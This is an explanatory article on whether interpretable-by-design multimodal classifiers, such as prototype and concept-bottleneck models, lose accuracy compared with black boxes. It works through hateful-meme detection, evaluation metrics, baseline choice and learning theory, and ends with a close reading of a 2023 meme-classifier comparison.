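# Explainability and accuracy in multimodal classifiers: do interpretable designs lose performance?

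## What is being compared, and how is a loss of accuracy measured?

A multimodal classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case by combining several kinds of input, called modalities, such as images, text, sound, tables of measurements or genetic sequences. A hospital system may combine a scan with the patient's record, and a social network may combine a meme's picture and caption to decide whether the meme is hateful. Most multimodal classifiers are now neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights), and people cannot follow how a network of that size gets from input to label.

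Some researchers therefore build classifiers whose decisions people can follow. The usual view is that these classifiers sacrifice some accuracy. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists the trade-off between performance and transparency among the points on which earlier surveys agree. The claim is hard to check because it doesn't specify which classifier the interpretable one is compared with or which measure of accuracy is used.

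### One meme, from picture and caption to label

Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook released the Hateful Memes dataset in 2020. One meme they made to illustrate it shows a skunk under the caption "Love the way you smell today". Neither the image nor the caption is offensive alone. *Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) reproduces the meme beside two harmless variants. One replaces the skunk with a rose, and the other keeps the skunk but changes the caption to refer to a skunk instead of "you". The dataset deliberately includes such variants so that a classifier using only one modality will fail.

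The picture first goes into an image encoder and the caption into a text encoder. An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Many meme classifiers use CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the internet. The training moved the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) uses a version of CLIP that processes the picture in patches and the caption in word-sized pieces. Each encoder returns 512 numbers, none of which represents "skunk" by itself.

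The classifier now has two lists and needs one. This step is fusion. The simplest kind averages the two lists number by number, and another simple kind lays them end to end, which gives 1,024 numbers. Guo and colleagues first shorten each list to 128 numbers and then use a gate: a small network computes a value $g$ between 0 and 1 for each meme, and the fused list is

$$h = g \cdot h_{\text{image}} + (1-g) \cdot h_{\text{text}}$$

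so a meme with $g = 0.7$ leans on its picture. Kumar and Nandakumar multiply instead. They take every number in the image list times every number in the text list, which with 1,024 numbers per modality makes over a million products, and each product can respond to a pairing such as a skunk together with "you". Their cheaper variant keeps only the products of numbers in the same position. All of these count as intermediate fusion. Early fusion feeds picture and text into one joint network from the start, and late fusion gives each modality a complete classifier of its own and combines the two outputs.

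The last part of the classifier is the head, which turns the fused embedding into a label. A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results, once for "hateful" and once for "harmless". A neural head adds more layers between the embedding and the output. Either way, the output is a score, say 0.83 for "hateful", and a threshold (often 0.5) determines the label.

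Developers also choose whether to freeze the encoders, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, or fine-tune them, which trains those weights further on memes. Guo and colleagues freeze CLIP's 151 million weights and train only the roughly 350,000 in their fusion step and head. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) describes freezing as a frequent choice in earlier work on memes. One reason is that Hateful Memes has only 8,500 training examples, and a very large network can fit the quirks of such a small set without learning anything that carries over to new memes.

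An encoder with a neural head, frozen or fine-tuned, is the usual black-box classifier: one whose route from input to label people cannot follow.

### Explained afterwards, or interpretable by design

Suppose the black box labels the skunk meme hateful and a moderator wants to know why. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied after the classifier has made its prediction. One such procedure deletes words or blanks out parts of the picture and records how far the score falls. Another traces the score back through the network and colours the regions of the picture that influenced it most. Neither procedure changes the classifier, so neither can reduce its accuracy. But the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the prediction. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable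 Neural Networks* that post-hoc methods struggle with faithfulness.

A model is interpretable by design if it computes its prediction through the steps that it shows as its explanation. The system in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) can classify a meme in two ways, only one of which is interpretable by design. Frozen CLIP encoders and a small trained network first produce one embedding for the whole meme. Then either a conventional head turns the embedding into a probability, or the system retrieves the training memes with the most similar embeddings and takes a weighted vote of their labels, with closer memes counting for more. If the vote determines the prediction, the retrieved memes are an explanation by design, because replacing them with others may change the label. If the conventional head produces the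 prediction and a developer merely displays the same memes next to it, they are a post-hoc explanation.

An interpretable design might lower a model's accuracy only if it forces the model to decide through steps people can follow. Ji and colleagues define self-interpretable networks partly by requiring the explanation to arrive at the same time as the prediction. That test is too weak here, because a network could output a sentence alongside its label without using the sentence to choose the label, and there would then be no reason to expect a loss of accuracy.

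*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" for how understandable a model's internals are and "explainability" for post-hoc analysis. The other two surveys treat the words as synonyms.

Models described as interpretable by design are also rarely interpretable throughout. Wan and colleagues observe that research concentrates on the head and the embeddings it receives, and that work on the encoders is at an early stage. In the voting system above, a moderator can check which memes counted towards the result and how much weight each had, but not why the encoder placed those memes close to the skunk.

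Five kinds of interpretable design recur in the literature. One is the example-based classifier, which finds the training cases most similar to the new one and takes a vote over their labels. Those cases are the explanation for its prediction.

A prototype classifier uses a small set of representative cases, or parts of cases, for each class. Developers choose these prototypes, or the training process learns them. The classifier scores each class by how closely a new input resembles that class's prototypes.

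A concept bottleneck model first scores concepts that people have named, which for the meme might be "animal" or "remark about someone's body". It then predicts the label from those scores alone.

An additive model computes a separate contribution for each modality or feature and adds the contributions together, while a decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Given enough time, a reader could redo the sum or retrace the path by hand.

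In the fifth kind, a language model gives the label along with its reasons in ordinary sentences. These written reasons may help produce the label or may only accompany it, so this kind is the least clear fit for the heading "by design".

### Accuracy and its rivals

Accuracy in the strict sense is the share of test cases that a classifier labels correctly. It misleads when one class is rare. Take an invented test set of 1,000 memes, of which 100 are hateful, and two invented classifiers:

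| | Hateful, caught | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 890 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |

A classifies 930 memes correctly and B classifies 890, so A has the higher accuracy, 93.0% to 89.0%. But A misses most of the hateful memes. A program that labeled every meme as not hateful would have an accuracy of 90.0%, also higher than B's.

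Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of correct answers in each class. A gets 40% of the hateful memes and 98.9% of the harmless ones right, which averages to 69.4%. B gets 80% and 90% right, which averages to 85.0%, so B now ranks above A instead of below it.

The F1 score of a class combines two quantities: precision (of the memes flagged as hateful, how many were hateful?) and recall (of the hateful memes, how many did the model flag?). It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low, and in terms of counts it equals

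$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

For the hateful class, this formula gives A an F1 of 80/150, or 53.3%, and B 160/270, or 59.3%. For the harmless class, it gives 96.2% and 93.6%. Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, which is 74.8% for A and 76.5% for B. B again scores higher, but only narrowly, because F1 counts false alarms against the number of memes flagged, not against the 900 harmless ones. If B had flagged 150 harmless memes instead of 90, its macro F1 would have been 69.2%, lower than A's, but its balanced accuracy would still have been higher, at 81.7%.

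The fourth measure, AUC (also written AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. If two hateful memes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hateful meme scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would raise accuracy on these five memes from 60% to 80% without changing the AUC. Guo and colleagues favour AUC for content moderation because different platforms may set different thresholds.

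These disagreements also occur in real systems. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for two black-box models on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19. Hate-CLIPper has an AUC of 89.7 and an accuracy of 84.8%. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA, a general model for images and text, has an AUC of 91.4, which is 1.7 points higher, but an accuracy of 79.1%, which is 5.7 points lower. If one of the two had been interpretable, whether interpretability seemed to help or hurt would have depended on the measure used.

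### The accuracy gap and its three baselines

The accuracy gap is the score of a black-box classifier minus the score of an interpretable one, in percentage points, with the same measure on the same test data. A positive gap means that the interpretable model did worse. The definition leaves open which black box to use, and papers differ on this more than on anything else. Suppose an interpretable meme classifier built on a frozen encoder scores 80%:

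| Black-box baseline (invented scores) | Its score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same frozen encoder, neural head | 80% | 0 points |
| Fine-tuned encoder, neural head | 84% | 4 points |
| Best published system | 93% | 13 points |

The same interpretable model can therefore appear to lose no accuracy, a little, or a great deal, depending on the comparison. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the interpretable part, because both classifiers use identical embeddings and differ only in what they do with them. In the second row, the encoder has had extra training that the interpretable model never got. The best published system may differ from the interpretable model in almost everything, including encoder size, training data and image resolution.

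In real results, the measured gap can vary just as widely with the baseline. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) tested a range of classifiers on photographs of skin lesions (images only, so not a multimodal task) and scored them by balanced accuracy. PIP-Net, a prototype classifier, reached 69.6% on a frozen encoder. A linear head on the same encoder reached 71.1%, and an attentive head, which learns how much weight to give each patch of the image, reached 76.4%. The best published results on the dataset lie between 85.3% and 87.5%. PIP-Net therefore trails the linear head by 1.5 points, the attentive head by 6.8 points and the best published results by 15.7 to 17.9 points. The published systems each followed their own protocol, and some benefited from pretraining on similar images or from higher resolution, which are advantages unrelated to prototypes.

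The two smaller figures show that using the same frozen encoder does not fully determine the baseline, because the head matters too. PIP-Net also compares images patch by patch, so the attentive head is its closer counterpart and 6.8 points is the fairer figure. Kumar and Nandakumar saw a similar spread among black-box meme classifiers that all used one frozen CLIP model, with AUCs from 0.799 to 0.858 depending on fusion and head. A weak baseline can hide an interpretable model's loss of accuracy. On the 500 validation memes of the Hateful Memes dataset, the plain averaging baseline of Guo and colleagues has an AUC of 0.49, slightly below chance. The simplest baseline of Kumar and Nandakumar, which uses a larger version of CLIP and joins the two lists end to end, reaches 0.77 on the same split. Nearly any working model would show a negative gap against Guo and colleagues' baseline.

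*CAMP* (Lopez Pellicer, Kenny and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of fine-tuning by keeping the interpretable head of a multimodal prototype classifier and changing only whether the encoders are fine-tuned. Across 16 datasets, the classifier's average score was 0.814 with frozen encoders and 0.842 with fine-tuned ones. Comparing the frozen version with a fine-tuned black box could therefore lead researchers to wrongly attribute a loss of about 2.8 points to the prototypes.

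A fine-tuned baseline is fair if the interpretable model is fine-tuned the same way. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP twice to sort news articles with pictures into categories. Accuracy was 98.1% with a concept bottleneck and 98.5% without one. This comparison is almost as clean as one with frozen encoders, but each training run adapts the encoder to its own head, so the two heads work from different embeddings. A gap of 0.4 points may also be sampling error.

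The best published system is still a useful baseline, because a hospital choosing between an interpretable classifier and the strongest one available needs to know the whole difference in accuracy, whatever its causes. But that difference changes whenever someone publishes a better black box. On Hateful Memes, Mei and colleagues report 72.0% accuracy for a standard fine-tuned CLIP and 82.1% for their own system, which is built on a model with seven billion weights. The gap for the same interpretable model could therefore differ by ten points depending on which of the two is the baseline.

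Even when an interpretable classifier and its baseline share a frozen encoder, the accuracy gap between them varies from one encoder to another. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) measures this gap as the accuracy of a trained linear head minus that of a prototype classifier on the same frozen network. Across the image encoders it covers, the gap ranges from −0.5 points, where the prototypes did slightly better, to 10 points.

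## Why might an interpretable classifier be less accurate?

### The chart and the reply

In a 2015 paper on predicting pneumonia risk, Rich Caruana and colleagues wrote that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) quotes this as one of many such statements. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, illustrated the same idea in its call for proposals on explainable AI with a chart that plots the performance of several learning methods against their explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees are at the explainable but less accurate end.

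In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticized the chart of accuracy against interpretability. She pointed out that it was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that a fair experiment could produce it, since comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 reveals little about the effect of interpretability.

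Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off, which is a narrower claim than saying there never is one. Her evidence comes mostly from what she calls structured data with meaningful features, that is, tables whose columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, already mean something to a person. She argues that on such data, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns turned into a probability) and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees.

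One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models, though. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that it is a black box mainly because its maker keeps it secret. A credit-scoring contest that the company FICO ran in 2018 is better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation added afterwards, but Rudin reports no difference in performance between the black boxes and the interpretable models.

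Rudin also describes how interpretability can raise accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection records, repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The large improvements came when the team could read a model, notice errors in the data, fix them and retrain. This kind of gain isn't possible on a benchmark with a fixed dataset.

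She concedes that the choice of algorithm does affect performance on images and sound, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Her case for interpretable image classifiers rests on prototype networks from her own group, which she describes as about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

### What a restriction does to error

Dziugaite and colleagues start with the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all classifiers that a developer is willing to consider. They don't define interpretability and assume only that someone can mark some of these classifiers as interpretable. The marked classifiers form a smaller set, $\mathcal{H}_I$. Training then means picking the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, from either $\mathcal{H}$ or $\mathcal{H}_I$.

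When a developer picks a classifier from a set of candidates, its error on new cases has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best candidate, the one the developer would pick with unlimited data. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different one because the training data were limited and contained accidental patterns.

Restricting $\mathcal{H}$ to interpretable classifiers cannot reduce approximation error, because $\mathcal{H}$ already contains all of them. In a formal framework where interpretable means simple, Sushant Agarwal proves that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is strictly more accurate and also fairer. However, training on limited data may not find that more complex classifier.

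Estimation error, on the other hand, can fall, since a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit an accident. The accuracy gap is therefore a difference between two quantities:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{(\text{rise in approximation error})}_{\text{zero or more}} - \underbrace{(\text{fall in estimation error})}_{\text{usually positive, shrinks with more data}}$$

The interpretable classifier loses accuracy if the first term is larger than the second, and gains accuracy if it is smaller. The two classifiers can be equally accurate because the terms cancel out or because both are close to zero, which happens when the data are plentiful and the smaller set contains a classifier about as good as the best.

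How much data is enough depends on the capacity of the set of classifiers. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that call a meme hateful if a single score exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give one meme either label, but with two memes, they can never label the lower-scoring one hateful and the higher-scoring one harmless. For a linear head without a constant term, the VC dimension equals the number of inputs. With $m$ training cases and VC dimension $C$, theory gives an upper bound on the estimation error that is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{C/m}$.

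Here is an invented example. A frozen encoder turns each meme into 1,024 numbers, and a linear head on those numbers has $C = 1024$. The interpretable alternative first computes 16 concept scores, each a fixed weighted sum of the same 1,024 numbers, and applies a linear head to the scores, so $C = 16$. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so everything the second classifier can do, the first can do too. Suppose the best possible errors are 10% and 14%, and the estimation error is exactly $0.1\sqrt{C/m}$:

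| Training memes | Black-box error | Interpretable error | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 + 16 = 26% | 14 + 2 = 16% | −10 points |
| 4,900 | 10 + 4.6 = 14.6% | 14 + 0.6 = 14.6% | 0 points |
| 160,000 | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8% | 14 + 0.1 = 14.1% | 3.3 points |

The interpretable model is more accurate than the other model, equally accurate or less accurate, depending only on the size of the training set. With still more memes, it would fall behind by close to 4 points, the difference between the two models' lowest possible errors. If 16 better concepts reduced the interpretable model's lowest possible error to 10%, it would be more accurate at every size in the table, though by only 0.7 points at 160,000 memes.

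The small-data advantage is probably exaggerated here. Few developers would fit 1,024 free weights to 400 memes without a safeguard such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early. These safeguards also restrict the black box, but they don't make it easier to understand. The real estimation error may also be much lower than $\sqrt{C/m}$, which is only an upper bound.

Dziugaite and colleagues also note that the larger set's estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to $C/m$, when the set contains a nearly perfect classifier. With 160,000 memes and constants ignored, that gives 0.64% for the 1,024-input head. If the 16-input head's best error is well above zero, its estimation error still shrinks at the slower rate, which gives 1%. The black box would then have lower approximation error and possibly lower estimation error too.

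Restricting a model to an interpretable form can also make a good model harder to find. Consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but computer scientists have shown that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast algorithm can always find a good one. Learning becomes fast if the algorithm can instead write the rule as a long chain of three-part conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features, the chain can have up to 64,000 conditions, too many for a person to read. Rudin makes a similar complaint about the standard decision-tree methods, which choose conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do. When an interpretable model scores badly, there may therefore be a better model of the same form that the algorithm failed to find.

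The theory fits some interpretable designs better than others. It assumes that training minimises mistakes over a set of possible classifiers fixed in advance. A linear head on fixed concept scores comes close to meeting this assumption, but a vote among the nearest training memes does not, because it involves no minimisation.

### Many good models, perhaps a simple one among them

The restriction argument doesn't show how much approximation error rises in practice. Rudin expects the rise to be small because of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models fit the same data about equally well.

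Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose training error is within some tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest achievable:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model that minimises it. If the best model mislabels 10% of the training memes and $\theta$ is 5 percentage points, every model in $\mathcal{F}$ that mislabels at most 15% belongs to the set.

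To illustrate their argument, suppose there are 100,000 possible models, 1% are accurate enough to be in the Rashomon set, and the simple models are distributed at random among all 100,000. With 526 simple models, at least one is almost certain to be accurate too. If only 0.1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, it takes 5,156 simple models to reach the same level of certainty.

Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the random-sample case artificial. Their more realistic theorem instead assumes that models that behave similarly have similar errors, and that close to every good complex model there is a simple one that behaves almost the same way. Under these two assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain many simple models. This result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is also harder to check. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most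 of their conditions are not easy to verify for the methods and data that people use in practice.

They tested the idea on 38 classification datasets from the public UCI repository, most with 15 to 25 features. For each dataset, they sampled 250,000 decision trees per training split to estimate the share of good models, and separately trained five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Where the share of good models was relatively large, all five performed within about 5 points of each other, and the simple ones held up on new data. The reverse did not always hold, as the algorithms sometimes agreed even when the estimated share was small. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) nevertheless repeats their practical advice to run several different algorithms first, because if they perform similarly, a simpler model of similar accuracy may well exist.

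Semenova and colleagues set the tolerance $\theta$ at 5 points, so a model in the Rashomon set may have a training error up to 5 points higher than the best model's. A model can therefore count as "almost equally accurate" and still trail the best one by several times the 1.5 points that separate PIP-Net from a linear head.

The assumption about nearby simple models is harder to defend for raw pixels and text. Moving the skunk slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values but not the label, so no short rule about individual pixels will behave like a good image classifier. Rudin herself writes that sparsity, the use of only a few features, makes no sense for pixels. A rule about single words also fails on "Love the way you smell today", because every word in it is harmless in most captions. Semenova and colleagues warn that the decision trees they sampled may be a poor substitute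 for other models on image data. Their collection includes one image dataset, of handwritten zeros and ones, which are easy enough to tell apart that a small set of models can achieve high accuracy.

A pretrained encoder removes part of this difficulty. A simple model such as a linear head often works well on the embedding it makes from a picture, so the Rashomon argument may well apply to embeddings. But although a linear head is mathematically simple, its weights apply to numbers that mean nothing to a moderator. Making it interpretable requires a further restriction, such as using only named concepts or resemblance to known cases. The theorem does not establish whether any accurate models meet that restriction.

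### The evidence from tables

Researchers have tested the trade-off most thoroughly on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on UCI datasets. That can still leave a noticeable gap. If predictive power means the improvement in accuracy over always guessing the most common class, and a complex model improves accuracy by 30 percentage points, a simple model with 90% of its power would be 3 points less accurate.

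Newer interpretable models are more flexible than the ones Hand had. In a generalised additive model, each column's contribution follows a learned curve, so risk can rise with age up to 60 and then level off, for example. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven standard ones on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 training runs in all. This matters because, as Rudin notes, changing an algorithm's settings can affect its score more than switching to another algorithm does, and researchers often tune their own method more than the baselines. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data, though additive models could still lose on some of the datasets.

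*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a 2026 review of published comparisons, found a pattern that fits the restriction argument. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more columns, while additive models stayed competitive on small ones. The networks' advantage also narrowed over time. Many of the reviewed papers did not fully report the size of their datasets or networks, so the review does not establish at what size the networks start to do better.

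Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, studied two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. They trained three black-box models, each built from many decision trees, and four interpretable models: a single tree, two kinds of linear regression and logistic regression. Since the school could tutor and the assessors could visit at most a quarter of the students or houses, they also measured precision within the quarter that each model scored highest.

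| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% | under 1 point |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 77% | 77% | 0 points |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% | under 1 point |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 85% | 78% | 7 points |

The trade-off almost disappears when the models are compared only on accuracy, but a dummy classifier already reaches 77% on the student data and 75% on the housing data, only 12 to 14 points below the best models. On the measure that decides which houses an assessor visits, the black box is clearly better. Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. On the student data, the single decision tree reached only 82%, 7 points below the best black box, while logistic regression was nearly level with it. Two columns in the student data, on absences and failed classes, included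 information from the year being predicted, which made the task easier for every model. Bell and colleagues consider this harmless because it helped both kinds of model, but it may also have hidden differences between them.

They then examined explainability, the other axis of DARPA's chart. For each task, 168 people who worked in education or real estate tried to predict a model's output for a given case and name its most important feature. Overall, they did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many people shown a decision tree picked the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. The wording of the question about the most important feature confused some participants, which weakens the result, but the study is a reason not to assume that a model is easy to understand because it belongs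 to an interpretable family.

All of these studies begin with columns that people chose and named, such as age, floor area or number of absences, so both kinds of model benefited equally from having meaningful features. In a multimodal classifier, the encoder produces the features, and they have no names. Leaving them unnamed may reduce accuracy only slightly, but part of the model then stays opaque. Requiring names adds a restriction that doesn't apply to an additive model of a spreadsheet. The success of additive models on spreadsheets also doesn't show that a classifier can label a picture and its caption accurately by adding their separate contributions, because the label may depend on how the two combine.

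The tabular results apply most directly to the tabular data in multimodal problems. If a hospital combines a scan with a patient's record, these results are a good reason to try an additive model on the record, but they provide almost no information about the scan.

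## What did the 2023 comparison of example-based and prototype-based meme classifiers find?

Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) ran an early test on multimodal data in *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification*, a preprint they revised for a 2023 workshop as *Explainable Classification of Internet Memes*. They built two classifiers for offensive memes. Both use the same frozen encoders and explain a prediction by showing the user similar memes from the training data. But only one makes its prediction by comparing memes. The other is an ordinary neural network, and a separate search finds the similar memes after the network makes its prediction.

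### Two collections of memes

One of the two datasets is Hateful Memes, which includes deliberately built harmless variants. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Annotators removed memes with slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture. They rebuilt the remaining memes by placing each caption on a licensed stock photo that kept the meaning.

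The test set has 1,000 memes. Half are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. In 40% of the memes, the hate depends on the combination of picture and caption, and in another 10% the picture or the caption is hateful by itself. Harmless variants of hateful memes make up 40%, and the last 10% are other harmless memes. A new group of trained annotators reached an accuracy of 84.7%.

The other dataset is MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification). Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, gathered its memes from Twitter, Reddit and meme-sharing sites for a competition. It has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes, and half of each set is misogynous. The first task is to decide whether a meme is misogynous, and it is scored by macro F1. The second is to identify which of four types of misogyny apply (shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence),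 and a meme can belong to several. It is scored by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four types and gives common types more weight.

Thakur and colleagues found that every model they tested scored higher on misogyny detection than on Hateful Memes. They attribute this to misogyny being directly tied to mentions of women, while hate is more open-ended.

### One set of embeddings, two ways to decide

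The comparison covered three frozen encoders and one combination of a picture encoder with a text encoder. BERT is a language model trained on books and Wikipedia. BERTweet has the same architecture, but its training data was 850 million English tweets, so it should handle slang better. CLIP encodes the picture and can also pick up some of the text printed on a meme. The combination joins the CLIP and BERTweet embeddings end to end.

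The example-based classifier passes these embeddings through a neural head. Three layers shorten each embedding to 512, then 256, then 128 numbers, and a final layer turns the 128 numbers into a probability for each label. After making the prediction, the system explains it by comparing the meme's 128 numbers with those stored for every training meme and displaying the closest memes. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

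The prototype-based classifier is xDNN, short for explainable deep neural network, which Angelov and Soares (2020), in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*, designed for images. It needs only one pass through the training data. The algorithm first rescales the embeddings, then goes through the training cases of each class one at a time and computes a density for each:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x-\mu \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

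Here $x$ is the case's embedding, $\mu$ is the average embedding of its class and $\sigma^2$ measures how spread out the embeddings are. A case at the average has a density of 1, and the density falls towards 0 as the distance from the average grows.

The first case in a class becomes its first prototype. A later case becomes a new prototype if its density is at least as high as the highest among the existing prototypes, or at least as low as the lowest. Otherwise it joins the nearest prototype, which moves slightly towards it. If the existing prototypes' densities range from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, a case at 0.8 or 0.3 becomes a prototype and a case at 0.5 does not.

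To classify a new meme, xDNN computes its similarity to every prototype $p$ with a formula of the same shape:

$$S(x,p) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert x-p \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

The meme gets the class of the most similar prototype. Angelov and Soares write the result as a rule that a person can read: if the image resembles prototype 1, or prototype 2, and so on, it belongs to this class.

### Why only xDNN tests an interpretable design

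The example-based system's predictions do not depend on the memes it retrieves. Its explanations are therefore post-hoc and do not reduce accuracy, and its scores are those of a black box with a neural head on frozen encoders. In xDNN, the prototype-based system, deleting the most similar prototype can change the label. The difference between the two systems' scores is therefore an accuracy gap between xDNN and a black-box baseline.

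Thakur and colleagues say that the example-based explanations are post-hoc and that the prototypes are part of the decision, but they present both systems as explainable methods and compare them with outside black boxes. They conclude that meme classifiers "can balance the goals of explainability and good accuracy", yet the better scores behind that conclusion come from the example-based system, whose classifier is itself a black box. A reader who skips the description of the method could easily take those scores as evidence that interpretable classifiers perform as well as black boxes.

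The displayed memes still give a user some idea of which memes the head gives similar probabilities. Only one layer separates the 128 numbers from the label, so two memes with nearly the same 128 numbers get nearly the same probability.

### The scores

With CLIP and BERTweet together, xDNN trailed the neural head by 5 to 6 points on all three tasks:

| Task and measure | Neural head | xDNN | Gap | Reference systems, mean | Reference systems, best |
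|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny detection, macro F1 | 70.1% | 64.8% | 5.3 points | 68.0% | 83.4% |
| Misogyny types, weighted F1 | 68.8% | 62.6% | 6.2 points | 66.3% | 73.1% |
| Hateful Memes, accuracy | 60.9% | 55.4% | 5.5 points | 59.4% | 64.7% |

xDNN also did worse with each of the other three encoders. Over all twelve comparisons, the gap ranges from 4.1 points (CLIP on Hateful Memes) to 7.6 points (BERTweet on Hateful Memes).

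When scores are this low, similar gaps between two classifiers can represent different shares of the improvement over random guessing. On Hateful Memes, the neural head scores 10.9 points above guessing and xDNN 5.4 points above, so the interpretable design loses half of the improvement. On misogyny detection, where random guessing would score about 50%, it loses roughly a quarter.

Thakur and colleagues report no margins of error, but the MAMI competition offers a rough guide. Fersini and colleagues grouped teams whose scores might differ only by chance, using McNemar's test, which is based on the cases where one classifier is right and the other wrong. Within each group, misogyny detection scores differed by at most 3.7 points, so a gap of 5.3 points on the same 1,000 memes is probably not due to chance.

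For Hateful Memes, the study's preprint reports macro F1 and the other version reports accuracy. In macro F1, the neural head scores 58.3% and xDNN 54.1%, a gap of 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 in accuracy. With CLIP alone, the gap is 1.7 points in macro F1 and 4.1 in accuracy. On a balanced test set, the two measures are equal if a classifier makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other, and macro F1 is lower otherwise. The MAMI scores are identical in both versions, so the models probably didn't change. If they didn't, the neural head over-predicted one label more than xDNN did, and a better threshold might have raised its score.

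### How strong was the baseline?

The MAMI reference scores in the table summarise the results of the 65 teams that competed on misogyny detection and the 41 that competed on misogyny types, although Thakur and colleagues describe them as coming from six baselines. The organisers' own best baseline scored 65.0% on detection and 62.1% on types, almost level with xDNN.

The Hateful Memes figures seem to come from an early version of the dataset paper, since *Hateful Memes Challenge* (2021) also cites 64.7% as the best model's accuracy. In the revised dataset paper, the eleven systems average 62.8% and the best reaches 69.5%. Thakur and colleagues' best model falls about 2 points below that average, although they write that it consistently beats the average baseline.

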